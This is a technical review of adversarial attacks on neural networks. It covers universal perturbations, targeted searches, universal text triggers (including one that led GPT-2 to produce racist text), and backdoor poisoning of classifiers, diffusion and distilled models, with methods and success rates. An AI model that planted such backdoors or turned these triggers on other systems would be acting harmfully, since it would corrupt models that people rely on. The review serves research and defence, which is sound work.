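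The number of recordings that flipped did depend on the class. Vectors for "left" flipped 32.6% on average and those for "unknown" 30.3%, while the other ten classes ranged from 16.9% to 25.5%. The most likely explanation is therefore that the features in the perturbation determine which class the inputs land in, and that an untargeted search tends to find features of the classes to which the network is most sensitive. Similarly, Ye and colleagues found that on VGG-16, "brain coral" was easier to reach as a named target than any of ten randomly chosen classes.

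Some of the disagreement between the two accounts may be about wording. If a small step in one direction raises the score for "left" on most recordings, then the region for "left" lies close to most recordings in that direction. Vadillo and colleagues report a strong connection between dominant classes and the directions shared by the boundaries near different recordings. The speech results count against the idea that the sheer size of a label's region explains its dominance, regardless of direction. A simple further test would be to subtract the perturbation instead of adding it. The change would be the same size, so a label should still receive most of the flipped inputs if its region is large on all sides, but should lose them if it depends on the perturbation's features.

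The search method may add to the concentration. In their untargeted search, Zhang, Benz and colleagues lower the correct label's score relative to the highest wrong score. They also let the search raise that wrong score, so that it can settle on a dominant class by itself. Once one label leads on many images, further steps favour it. This can't be the whole cause, since the searches by Ye and colleagues and by Vadillo and colleagues have no term that raises the highest wrong score and still produce dominant labels.

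### Which kind of unpredictability survives

The labels are random in the sense that the attacker didn't choose them, but in these measurements the inputs didn't scatter randomly across labels. Even on AlexNet, the least concentrated of the nine image networks, the most common label received about 350 times its usual share. Wu and Zhang's phrase "entirely random" is therefore wrong for the perturbations researchers have measured this way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues make the opposite claim, that images carrying a universal perturbation usually all end up in one class. This is closer to the counts, but too strong for AlexNet and ResNet-50.

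How well an attacker can predict the label before the search depends on what they have already seen. They have little basis for a guess on an unfamiliar network with a thousand classes. After a few searches on the speech network, however, an attacker who guessed "left or unknown" would have been right nine times in ten. The dominant label of another network is a less reliable guide. After an attack on VGG-16, "brain coral" would have been a good guess for VGG-19 but a bad one for either ResNet.

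Uncertainty about which label inputs will receive mostly disappears once the search has finished. The attacker can run the network on the perturbation alone and see the label, or add the perturbation to some test images and count the resulting labels. A fixed network always gives the same input the same label, so the outcome is no longer random.

### Repeating the search until the label suits

An attacker could exploit this by running an untargeted search several times, checking the dominant label after each run, and keeping a perturbation whose label is useful. This is an inference from the ten speech runs and not a tested attack.

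An attacker who wanted "left" would probably need only one or two runs, while one who wanted "up" might need many more. If "up" has a one-in-ten chance per run, the attacker needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but that one-in-ten figure is uncertain because it rests on a single occurrence in ten runs. "Stop" never came first in the ten runs, which is consistent with a chance per run as high as 26% or as low as zero, so the attacker can't be sure that any number of runs will be enough.

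The method works better for an attacker when any of several labels would do the same damage, because the chance of success per run is then the sum of the labels' separate chances. Barring unwanted labels, as Vadillo and colleagues did, also changes these chances, and barring every wrong label except one would make the search targeted.

Running the search again on reshuffled images produces different perturbations, but these can share a dominant label. A perturbation also does little to inputs that already have its dominant label. In the speech experiments, it mostly made the network more confident about those inputs, and their fooling rate was practically zero. An attacker who wanted recordings of "left" misheard would therefore have to discard most of the perturbations the search commonly finds.

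Each search is still untargeted, but the procedure as a whole is targeted because the attacker rejects every perturbation that doesn't lead to the desired label. Before using the perturbation, the attacker can name its label and measure an attack success rate on fresh inputs, as with a backdoor. But a single run of the original algorithm can take hours, so it usually makes more sense to target the desired label from the start.

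## Naming the label in a universal search

An attacker can also search a clean model for a universal perturbation that pushes images to one chosen label, and the search often succeeds. The network and size cap stay the same, and the attacker still uses a single perturbation for all images, but an image now counts as a success only if the network gives it the chosen label. Under the same cap, a targeted perturbation usually succeeds on fewer images than an untargeted one.

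### The two losses side by side

A gradient search can't optimize the fooling rate or the attack success rate directly. Each rate changes only when an input crosses a decision boundary, so a tiny change to v usually leaves it unchanged. Searches therefore use a smooth substitute, most often the cross-entropy loss. For a label y, this loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to y. It is near zero when p_y is close to one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

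| | Untargeted search | Search for the label t |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one input | k(x + v) ≠ k(x) | k(x + v) = t |
| Direction of the search | Raise the average of −log p_y | Lower the average of −log p_t |
| Label in the loss | y, the input's own label, which differs between inputs | t, the same for every input |
| Stopping test | Enough labels have changed | Enough inputs have the label t |

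Only the sign and the label change in the formula, but the gradient can point in a quite different direction. Suppose a network gives a picture the probabilities 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "lynx" and 0.1 for "doormat". The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each score is that label's probability, minus 1 for the label in the loss. The untargeted step raises the loss for "cat", which pushes the three scores by −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. The targeted step lowers the loss for "doormat", which pushes them by −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9. The untargeted step raises the score for "lynx" most, because "lynx" was already in second place, while the targeted step lowers it.

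The losses also weight flipped pictures differently. As the probability of "doormat" approaches 1, all three targeted pushes shrink to zero, so the average comes to depend mostly on the pictures that still lack the label. In the untargeted search, the push on "cat" grows towards −1 as its probability falls, so a flipped picture keeps its influence. Shafahi and colleagues capped each image's contribution to deal with this.

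Hirano and Takemoto made the equivalent change to the image-by-image algorithm of 2017. For each image x, their version does the following:

1. If the classifier already gives x + v the label t, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, take one gradient step of fixed length that lowers the loss for t.
3. If the image now has the label t, add the step to v and shrink the result to fit the cap. If it doesn't, discard the step.

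The search ends when every image has the label t or after a set number of passes. At the start, only images within one step of the target's region can change v, because of the check in (3). As v grows, it can bring other images close enough to change it too.

### How often images reach the named label

On CIFAR-10, Hirano and Takemoto tried all ten labels as targets. Perturbations with 5% of the ℓ₂ length of an average image got more than 80% of test images classified as the target, and above 10% the rate was close to 100%. Targeting was harder on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The table shows the share of 10,000 test images classified as each of three targets, with the perturbation's length capped at 3,000 and 4,000, about 6% and 8% of an average image's length.

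| Target label | VGG-16, cap 3,000 / 4,000 | VGG-19, cap 3,000 / 4,000 | ResNet-50, cap 3,000 / 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 57.6% / 80.6% | 55.2% / 80.1% | 66.5% / 89.8% |
| Broccoli | 29.0% / 59.5% | 30.5% / 59.4% | 46.6% / 73.9% |
| Stone wall | 46.7% / 74.5% | 48.1% / 72.9% | 74.4% / 91.3% |

Random vectors of the same length sent fewer than 1% of images to any of these labels, so length alone doesn't explain the perturbations' effect. The perturbations' success rates were at most 1.2 percentage points lower on new images than on those used in the search.

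Universal perturbations succeeded much less often on VGG-16 when the search named a label. The untargeted search of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with perturbation length capped at 2,000, changed the model's label on 90.3% of images. Hirano and Takemoto's targeted search used a perturbation 50% longer and sent 29.0% of images to "broccoli". The algorithms differ, so some of this gap may come from the method. Hirano and Takemoto suggest that hitting one class is harder when there are more classes, and that searching on training images instead of validation images might have raised their rates.

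"Broccoli" was the hardest of the three targets on every network, but the easiest was "golf ball" on both VGG networks and "stone wall" on ResNet-50. How easily an attacker can reach a label therefore depends on the network as well as the label.

Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2021) offer a cleaner comparison in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, because they used one method for both aims. They trained a generator network to turn random noise into a perturbation while the classifier's weights stayed fixed. Their loss gives a weight of 0.7 to the cross-entropy and 0.3 to a term that rewards strong activity in the classifier's first layer. The early layers of different networks resemble one another, so disturbing them should help a perturbation transfer. This term contains no label and is the same in both versions, so the two losses differ only in the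 sign of the cross-entropy and the label it uses.

With a max-norm cap of 10, Hashemi and colleagues' untargeted perturbations changed between 90.4% and 95.7% of labels on four ImageNet networks. Under the same cap, targeted perturbations changed the label to "hen" for 74.65% of images and to "soccer ball" for 76.75%. The average over ten randomly drawn targets was 66.57%, which they compare with the 52.0% that Poursaeed and colleagues reported for an earlier generator in 2018. The newer method is probably better, but if the two groups drew different labels, part of the difference could be luck, given how much the success rates for "broccoli" and "golf ball" differed.

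These figures date from 2018 to 2021 and concern even older image networks. They show that small perturbations could make those networks output chosen labels, but they are a poor guide to the rates on current networks. Researchers have continued to run targeted universal searches, as in the 2025 attack on CLIP by Huang and colleagues.

### Choosing the source classes as well

A perturbation that makes a classifier label everything "hen" is easy to notice, because the classifier fails on every kind of picture. Some attackers may prefer to cause errors only on certain source classes, which they can do with or without naming a target label.

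*CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) specifies the source classes but no target label. The perturbation should change the label of images from the chosen classes to any other label, while images from the remaining classes keep theirs. On a CIFAR-10 network, one such perturbation cut accuracy from 90.9% to 9.4% on five chosen classes, and from 92.4% to 82.2% on the other five.

Making the perturbation selective took deliberate effort. When Zhang and colleagues searched with images from only five of CIFAR-100's hundred classes, the resulting perturbation was nearly universal, lowering accuracy by 63.2 percentage points on those five and by 53.7 points on the other 95. To limit this, they draw half of each batch from the classes they want to spare and add a loss to keep the predicted labels for those classes unchanged.

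Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, choose both the source class and the target class. An attacker might want "turn right ahead" signs, and no others, to be classified as "turn left ahead". Their loss for the source class has two parts. One lowers the original label's score until it is no longer the highest, and the other raises the target's score until it leads by a set margin. Each part stops at its own threshold so that it doesn't overwhelm the separate loss that preserves predictions for the other classes.

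With a max-norm cap of 15, the attack worked best on German traffic signs. In one of the ten source-target pairs tested, every sign of the source class received the target label, while fewer than 2% of other signs did. On ImageNet, an average of about 75% of source-class images and about 16% of all other images received the target label.

Some pairs of classes were much easier to flip than others. One ImageNet network labelled 94% of photocopiers "castle", while another labelled only 58% of theatre curtains "brass". ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so these figures correspond to 47 and 29 images. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but differences of a few points between other pairs could be.

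Benz and colleagues also tested the attack without the protective loss. The perturbations then sent nearly all the source images to the target, but also an average of 74.5% of the other images on ImageNet and 98.7% on CIFAR-10. Without that loss, a search aimed at one source class therefore produces something close to a universal targeted perturbation. Giving the loss more weight protects more of the other images but makes the attack less successful. In one ImageNet test, doubling the weight cut the share of other images sent to the target from 21.4% to 9.0% and lowered the success rate only from 94% to 90%, but at ten times the weight the attack no longer worked.

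### Universal triggers for text

A universal adversarial trigger, as Wallace and colleagues define it, has to produce a specific prediction, and "universal" refers only to the inputs. If a; x is the trigger a followed by the text x, the search looks for the a that minimises

E_x[L(f(a; x), t)],

the average loss for the target label t over texts from the dataset. This is the targeted image loss with joining in place of addition.

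The search itself has to work differently, because words have no small changes. A pixel value can go up by one, but nothing lies a tiny step away from "the". Language models do, however, represent each token as a vector of numbers, its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. Wallace and colleagues use the gradient to estimate what would happen if they replaced a trigger token with embedding e by another with embedding e′:

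change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current token sits at (0, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1). Replacing the token with one at (−1, 1) should change the loss by −3, one at (1, 3) by −1 and one at (−2, −2) by −2. The token at (−1, 1) is therefore the most promising. Scoring a whole vocabulary this way takes one short multiplication per token, and for all the models in the study, scoring the whole vocabulary took less computation than running the model once.

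The formula is a linear approximation around the current token, and other words can be far away in embedding space, so the estimate can be badly off. Wallace and colleagues therefore take the best 20 to 100 candidates for each position, depending on the task, and compute the actual loss for each on a batch of texts. They start from a filler such as "the the the" and repeat the replacements until the trigger stops changing.

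Universal trigger searches can also use beam search, which keeps several partly improved triggers at once instead of only the best. At each position, from left to right, it tries the leading candidate tokens in each surviving trigger and keeps the few versions with the lowest loss. This helps when two tokens work well only in combination. Beam search made little or no difference for classification but improved results substantially on question answering.

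For a sentiment model, which labels film reviews positive or negative, the search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Placed in front of positive reviews, it cut the model's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, the search found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. The researchers had barred words that express sentiment, because a model can reasonably react to a word like "amazing". On positive reviews, a one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%.

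The other classification task has three labels, so the choice of target matters more. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). With the word "nobody" added before the hypothesis, one model labelled 99.43% of entailment examples "contradiction", up from 1.96%. With "championship" instead, it labelled 98.40% of the same examples "neutral". An attacker could therefore change the model's label from entailment to either of the other two by adding a single word.

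"Nobody" also made the model classify 91.54% of neutral examples as contradiction. Much of this effect comes from a statistical shortcut the model had learned. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training hypotheses. An attacker may not need gradients to find such a trigger. The researchers picked the word "no" from the same statistics, and it reduced accuracy on entailment examples to 2.26%.

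The best trigger words lowered accuracy on contradiction examples by an average of only 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shared words between premise and hypothesis to predict "entailment", and a fixed trigger can't add the right shared words to every pair. This would explain why almost no examples flipped to "entailment", but not why so few contradiction examples flipped to "neutral", which shouldn't require shared words. "Joyously", one of the best words, flipped only 29% of them to "neutral".

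Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, used the same objective but added filters for grammar and fluency so that the triggers would read like ordinary phrases. They report that triggers cut accuracy from about 90% to as low as 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. But their triggers include "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and a model that labels a review negative after those words may be responding to their meaning. Even "bad bad bad", which they wrote by hand, cut accuracy on positive reviews to 38%. The study is therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable the model is to triggers that should be irrelevant.

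### When there are only two labels

Untargeted and targeted attacks can be the same when a model has only two labels. For example, if a model labels every review in a set positive, any label that changes must become negative, so the fooling rate equals the success rate of an attack that targets "negative".

This holds for the sentiment results, except for the reviews the model already got wrong. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 29.1%, so the model must have labelled the other 70.9% negative, up from 13.8% without the trigger.

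The untargeted and targeted losses also push any single review in the same direction, because lowering the probability of "positive" always raises that of "negative". But the gradient above shows that the untargeted push is proportional to the probability of "negative" and the targeted push to the probability of "positive". The untargeted loss therefore gives most weight to reviews that have already flipped, and the targeted loss to those that haven't. When the gradients are averaged over a batch, these different weights can favour different words, so the two searches may return different triggers even though they have the same definition of success.

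If the inputs come from both classes, the objectives themselves part. Suppose the model labels 500 reviews positive and 500 negative.

| Result | Reviews whose label changes | Reviews labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0% | 50% |
| Perfect untargeted trigger: every label swaps | 100% | 50% |
| Perfect trigger for "negative": every review becomes negative | 50% | 100% |

A perfect untargeted attack gets no more reviews classified as negative than no attack does, and a perfect attack targeting the negative label has a fooling rate of only 50%.

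A single pattern may be unable to flip labels in both directions. The simplest classifier computes a weighted sum w · x + b and answers "positive" if the result is above zero. Adding v to the input changes every sum by the same amount, w · v, so labels can flip in only one direction. On the balanced set, the highest possible fooling rate is 50%, and the perturbation that reaches it gives every input the same label, which makes the best untargeted attack on this classifier a perfect targeted attack as well.

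A pattern that swaps labels in both directions must affect different inputs differently, as the words "the opposite is true:" might for a human reader. Neural networks could in principle respond this way, but untargeted perturbations tend to push inputs toward dominant labels, which suggests that one-sided results are more common.

Wallace and colleagues searched separately for triggers in each direction, positive to negative and negative to positive, and tested each trigger on only one class of reviews. Their results would be the same whether "zoning tapping fiennes" makes the model label every review negative or swaps the two labels. Testing the trigger on negative reviews as well would distinguish between these two effects.

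### Targets that are not single labels

Question answering has no fixed list of labels, because the answer is a span of the input text. Wallace and colleagues put their chosen answer inside the trigger and searched for surrounding words that would make the model output it. For "where" questions, the chosen answer was "new york". The model's output matched it exactly 46.7% of the time, compared with 16.9% when "new york" alone preceded the passage.

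Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" without a new search gave a success rate of 49.2%. For "why" questions, replacing one violent phrase with another raised the rate from 31.6% to 44.5%. The words around the target phrase apparently make the model treat whatever they enclose as the answer. An attacker can therefore choose the target after the search, which isn't possible with a perturbation built for "broccoli".

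For text generation, Wallace and colleagues relaxed the target. They attacked GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever a user has written. A good continuation of a recipe differs from a good continuation of a news report, and no trigger could make the model produce one exact sentence after every input. They therefore aimed for a kind of content, racist text, and represented it with thirty sample statements. They then searched for six tokens that made such statements more likely.

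The researchers then judged 63 of 100 GPT-2 outputs explicitly racist. A larger version of the model, which they had not used in the search, produced 58 in 100. They acknowledge that these judgements are highly subjective, whereas success against a classifier can be measured by checking whether its label equals t.

The relaxed target shows that "targeted" and "untargeted" are the ends of a scale. Let S be the set of outputs the attacker would accept. The attack is targeted if S contains one label and untargeted if S contains every label except the current one. The GPT-2 attack lies in between, as would an attack on a road-sign classifier that accepts any speed limit above 50. Adding outputs to S can only make success easier, so a success rate means little unless the attacker fixes S before the search.

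### What the searcher cannot choose

Naming the label doesn't let the attacker choose the pattern. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) searched for perturbations that would push a network towards each of ten broad classes, such as birds, cars and fungi. The resulting perturbations resembled their target classes. When enlarged, they showed faint bird heads, outlines of cars and mushrooms. When the researchers tested random patches of the perturbations separately, the patches that looked most like the target class had the highest success rates.

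Searches from different starting points produced patterns that looked alike, and so did a search that penalized similarity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had concluded that a network's universal perturbations are diverse because the angles between them were wide. Park and colleagues doubt that such angles are the right measure, since shifting the same bird's head slightly can produce very different pixel values. Their evidence is mostly visual and concerns targeted perturbations, so untargeted ones may differ more. Patterns varied more when the target was narrower. On a network trained to tell bird species apart, each species produced its own pattern, one of which had an ostrich's neck.

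The attacker has more freedom with text. Wallace and colleagues reached a similar loss from several random starts, so many triggers work about equally well. They could also exclude whole lists of words. But an attacker who insists on a particular phrase has to accept whatever effect it has on the model.

An attacker also can't count on reaching a chosen label under a given cap. On VGG-16, 71% of images could not be moved to "broccoli" at a cap of 3,000, and no single word moved many examples to "entailment". Training can also increase the perturbation length needed to reach a label. Park and colleagues tested a network trained on adversarial examples with an ℓ₂ length of up to 6. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network had no effect on it, even when scaled up. They fooled it by searching on it directly and allowing a length of 30.

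As in the untargeted case, a failed search doesn't prove the goal is unreachable. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues' searches targeting "bird" and "cat" failed only occasionally, and other attempts succeeded under the same cap.

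## How a backdoor ties a chosen pattern to a chosen label

A backdoor attacker avoids the limits of searching for a trigger by changing the model. They choose a pattern and a label, then train the model to output that label when the input contains the pattern.

A targeted universal search and a backdoor attack can both lower the same loss, the average of L(f_θ(T(x)), t), where T(x) is the input x with the trigger applied, θ is the model's weights, and t is the target label. The search changes only the trigger, while backdoor training keeps the trigger fixed and changes θ.

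### Poisoned pairs and a two-part objective

A training set consists of pairs (x, y), an input and its label. The attacker adds poisoned pairs (T(x), t), which are marked inputs with the target label. Training on the mixture then minimises

Σ L(f_θ(x), y) + Σ L(f_θ(T(x)), t),

where the first sum covers the ordinary pairs and the second covers the poisoned ones. The attacker doesn't have to touch the training code, because the usual loss on the mixed set is already this sum.

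Suppose each stop sign appears twice, once plain with the label "stop" and once with a yellow square and the label "speed limit". A model that ignores the square must get one of the two wrong, so it can lower both sums only by responding to the square. If the plain copies were missing, the model could lower the second sum by labelling every stop sign "speed limit", which a buyer would soon notice.

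Gu and colleagues assume that the buyer accepts the attacker's model only if its accuracy on labelled data the buyer keeps private reaches a threshold a\*. The attacker never sees that data, so the model has to stay accurate on ordinary inputs in general.

They tested this most thoroughly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where every original image is dark. They poisoned a separate network for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. At most 0.09% of marked digits failed to get the target label, and the error on unmarked digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A larger share of poisoned images made the trigger more reliable but raised the error on ordinary digits, as expected when the second sum gains weight. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training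 set.

Average accuracy can hide damage to one class. An unpoisoned road-sign detector recognised 88.3% of unmarked speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues poisoned one detector with a yellow square and another with a picture of a bomb, and these recognised 82.9% and 76.3%. Average accuracy over all signs fell by only 0.7 and 2.9 percentage points. "Speed limit" was the target label, so a buyer who checked each class separately would have had reason to suspect that label.

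The objective also may not determine which inputs the trigger works on. If an attacker marks only zeros and labels them "two", the model may learn to classify every marked digit as "two", or only marked zeros, because both rules fit the poisoned pairs equally well. An attacker who wants the narrower rule has to add marked pictures of the other digits with their correct labels.

### Why the pattern can be arbitrary

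Gu and colleagues explain the backdoor with a hypothetical design in which one network classifies the image, a second network only detects the trigger, and a final layer outputs the attacker's label whenever the trigger is detected. A real attacker can't add a second network because the buyer specifies the architecture. The attacker therefore has to train the existing network's weights to detect the trigger as well.

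The researchers found signs of such detectors. In their digit networks, some filters in the first layer had specialised in detecting the trigger. The road-sign network they examined had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

The pattern therefore needs no prior connection with the target label. The network must be able to detect it, and it should rarely appear by accident. Pictures of a bomb and a flower worked slightly better than the yellow square. The poisoned detectors labelled 94.2% of stop signs with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower as "speed limit". Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if networks become robust to adversarial examples, because neural networks normally recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently.

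According to Gao and colleagues, an attacker has full control over a backdoor trigger, whereas a universal perturbation depends on the model. They add that backdoor triggers usually succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants a particular label.

The second difference depends on how large a perturbation the attacker may use. Hirano and Takemoto's largest targeted perturbations already worked on nearly every CIFAR-10 image, so a backdoor could hardly have done better there. Training could help more under a tighter cap. The first difference holds more generally, but the attacker may choose not to use the freedom it describes. A yellow square is easy to see, and an attacker who wants an invisible trigger may prefer a pattern that suits the model.

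### From any other label to one label

In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) objected that the flowers, logos and cartoons used as triggers in earlier backdoors were plainly visible. They wanted a trigger that people would overlook. In their main experiments, they used a mask v that changed no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255.

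Their simpler mask was a fixed pattern that raised one pixel in every block of four by the same amount. It did not depend on the images or the model, and they expected a network to learn a mask more easily if it suited both.

Liao and colleagues adapted the universal perturbation of 2017 into a backdoor trigger because it was faint and worked on many images. The original search accepts any wrong label, but they needed a particular label t and wanted to affect only one kind of sign. They therefore ran the search only on images of a source class c and replaced the condition k(x + v + r) ≠ k(x) with k(x + v + r) = t.

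The new condition changes the step r that the search takes for each image. Let f_c and f_t be the network's scores for the source class and the target label at the current point. Their difference, g = f_t − f_c, is negative as long as the source class leads. Let w = ∇f_t − ∇f_c, the direction in which the target catches up fastest. For a small step r, the difference changes by about w · r. The shortest step that brings it to zero points along w:

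r = (|g| / ‖w‖₂²) w.

The algorithm as printed in the paper omits the final w, which would leave a single number where the search needs a direction.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the target label's score trails by 5 points, and w is (3, 4). Then ‖w‖₂² is 25 and the step is (5/25) × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8). This step closes the gap exactly, because 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

The targeted search has to move toward t even if another label is much closer. One step may not be enough because the scores don't change linearly, so the algorithm repeats the calculation from each new point. A third label may still score higher than both c and t at a point exactly on the boundary between them.

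As in 2017, the search adds up the steps for many images and clips the result to the cap, but it doesn't require a minimum share of images to reach the target. Liao and colleagues considered it enough to push the source images towards the target's boundary, because training on poisoned pairs would take them across.

Suppose the target label's score trails the stop-sign label's by 10 points on an image of a stop sign, and adding the clipped mask closes 6 of them. The model still labels the image a stop sign, so the mask has failed as a universal perturbation. But training now has to close only the remaining 4 points for marked stop signs, instead of all 10 with a pattern that has no effect on the scores.

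### How much the training adds

Liao and colleagues tested both masks on 43 classes of German traffic signs. They chose five pairs of source class and target label, some at random and others because the signs looked similar or very different. One pair matched the source "no entry" with the target "ahead only", and another matched "keep right" with "keep left". They attacked one pair at a time and averaged the results.

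In some experiments, the attacker poisoned the data before training began, using 4,000 to 10,000 marked images (1.7% to 4.7% of the set). In others, the attacker poisoned the updates to a finished model, using 4 to 10 marked images per batch of 128. An attacker who didn't know the victim's model computed the searched mask on a substitute network. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the different numbers of poisoned images.

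| When the attacker poisons the data, and what they know | Searched mask | Fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, knows the training data | 94.8% to 97.6% | 62.9% to 93.2% |
| Before training, doesn't know the training data | 88.1% to 91.6% | 22.0% to 54.5% |
| During updates, knows the training data but not the model | 86.4% to 92.8% | 50.7% to 87.7% |
| During updates, knows neither | 85.1% to 93.1% | 51.5% to 80.6% |

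With two more settings included, in which the attacker knew the model, the searched mask exceeded 90% in 18 of 24 experiments. It lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary signs by at most about 1.2 percentage points, compared with up to 3.2 points for the fixed pattern.

The paper's text gives the fixed pattern's best result as 88.22%, but its table includes a result of 93.21%. The discrepancy matters less because the fixed pattern's results were erratic. In the most favourable setting, as the number of poisoned images rose from 4,000 to 10,000, its success rates were 72%, 63%, 93% and 88%, in that order. With only five pairs of signs, one good result is weak evidence. The searched mask's advantage was consistency, since its success rate never fell below 84.9%.

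On other datasets, the attacker didn't need to search for a trigger. With handwritten digits, a fixed pattern that changed pixel values by only 1 succeeded almost every time after the model had trained on just ten poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, both masks got more than 98% of aeroplanes labelled "bird". Liao and colleagues tried only one pair of classes on each of these datasets, but the results suggest that a faint trigger doesn't have to be a universal perturbation.

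They also measured what the searched mask does without any poisoning. An appendix reports how often it turned the source class into the target label, averaged over five pairs:

| Largest change to any pixel value | Attack success rate without poisoning |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 28.4% |
| 30 | 74.7% |
| 40 | 90.8% |

At the cap of 10 used for the backdoor, the mask alone hardly ever worked, so nearly all of the success rate depended on the training. At a cap of 40, the mask worked without poisoning, but Liao and colleagues judged it too strong to go unnoticed. These figures support Gao and colleagues' claim about success rates, at least for faint patterns.

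The figure of 1.6 percentage points understates what the search contributed, since the fixed pattern did worse with the same kind of training. A success rate counts only the images that cross the boundary, so it doesn't measure how much closer the mask brought the other 98%.

Slightly blurring the test images reduced the searched mask's success rate by 34.6% but barely affected the fixed pattern's. The researchers suggest that blurring destroys the structure that pushes images towards the target. An attacker who knows about the blurring can respond by poisoning the training set with blurred examples.

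### Later triggers made from universal perturbations

Planting a backdoor is harder for an attacker who supplies images but not their labels. Many dataset builders collect images from the internet and label them afterwards. The attacker can still mark images of the target class, which will get the target label anyway, and hope that the model connects the mark with the label. But the model can recognise these images without the mark, so training does little to make it rely on the mark.

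In *Silent Killer*, Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023) used a targeted universal perturbation as the mark. An earlier attack of this kind, which altered the labels, succeeded on 96% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images. Their version kept the correct labels and averaged 78.7% success on handwritten digits, though for some pairs of digits only about a quarter of the marked images got the target label. They suspect that the attack fails when the ordinary features of the target class are so easy to learn that the network learns those instead of the mark.

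To fix this, they adjusted the poisoned pictures so that training on them changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on falsely labelled pictures would. This raised the average on digits to 97.0%, with poisoned pictures making up 1% of the training set.

Lederer and colleagues also compared two triggers, a small colourful patch and a patch of the same size computed on a clean model, and prepared the poisoned pictures in the same way for both. The computed patch succeeded more often on all three networks, by an average of 46 percentage points. It did worst on the network where the search for a universal patch had gone badly. A good universal perturbation therefore seems to make a better trigger, which raises the question of how much of the attack's success comes from the perturbation alone.

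Other attackers have used an untargeted search to find the trigger and set the target only through training. In *UIBDiffusion*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024) attacked diffusion models this way. These models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A poisoned diffusion model produces ordinary pictures unless the starting noise contains the trigger, in which case it produces one particular picture.

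Han and colleagues computed their trigger on an image classifier, using a search that rewarded any change from the classifier's original prediction. They then trained the diffusion model to produce a fixed picture in response to this trigger. One of the pictures was a hat, which isn't among the ten classes of their dataset, CIFAR-10. The attack was targeted even though the search was untargeted, because the training determined how the model would respond to the trigger.

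When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the model produced the target picture every time. An earlier attack that used a visible pair of glasses as its trigger succeeded 56% of the time with the same share of poisoned images. A perturbation from the original 2017 algorithm reached only 43.75% in a separate comparison, so not every universal perturbation makes a good trigger. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each trigger shifts the distribution of the noise the diffusion model receives.

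### Testing the trigger on a clean model

A high attack success rate is ambiguous if the trigger is also a targeted universal perturbation. The model may have learned to respond to it, or the perturbation may have worked on the clean model all along. To tell the difference, the researcher can apply the same trigger to a clean model of the same design and subtract:

success due to the backdoor = success rate on the poisoned model − success rate on the clean model.

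A patch or a sticker needs this control too, because it may hide part of the object. Gu and colleagues included one when they tested whether a backdoor in an American road-sign network would survive retraining on Swedish signs. The trigger lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 70.2% on a Swedish network retrained from a clean network, and from 74.9% to 61.6% on one retrained from a backdoored network. So only about 2.5 of the 13.3 points lost on the second network would have been lost without the backdoor.

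The control is easier to pass with diffusion models, because a clean model has almost no chance of turning noise into one specific picture of a hat. Han and colleagues report a similarity of 0.00038 between the target picture and the output of a model trained without poisoning, on a scale where 1 means identical. With 5% poisoning, the similarity was 0.98. The 0.00038 figure is the same for all three attacks they compare, so they may have measured it only once, but separate measurements would be very unlikely to change the conclusion.

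With classifiers, a clean model's response to the trigger can account for nearly all of an attack's apparent success. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) examined attacks on knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". The attacker publishes a poisoned teacher and hopes that the backdoor passes to a student that the victim trains on clean data. Wang and Zhao suspected that some published attacks of this kind relied on universal perturbations that would have fooled a student with no backdoor just as well.

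They call a trigger weak if it has almost no effect on a clean model. Let p₀ be the share of inputs that the clean model already gives the target label. A trigger is weak if

Pr[k(T(x)) = t] ≤ p₀ + ε,

where ε is a small allowance such as 0.1. Their own search raises the probability of the target label, but stops doing so whenever the trigger succeeds on 5% of the images. The result resembles the faint mask of Liao and colleagues, which leaned towards the target without often reaching it.

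The table compares this attack, BackWeak, with an earlier one, ADBA. The figures are for teacher networks. ImageNet-50 is a set of 50 ImageNet classes.

| Attack and dataset | Success on the clean model | Success on the poisoned model | Difference in points | Accuracy without the trigger, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 3.2 | 90.6% and 73.8% |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 100.0% | 95.1 | 90.6% and 88.0% |
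| ADBA, ImageNet-50 | 1.2% | 90.1% | 88.9 | 74.1% and 27.3% |
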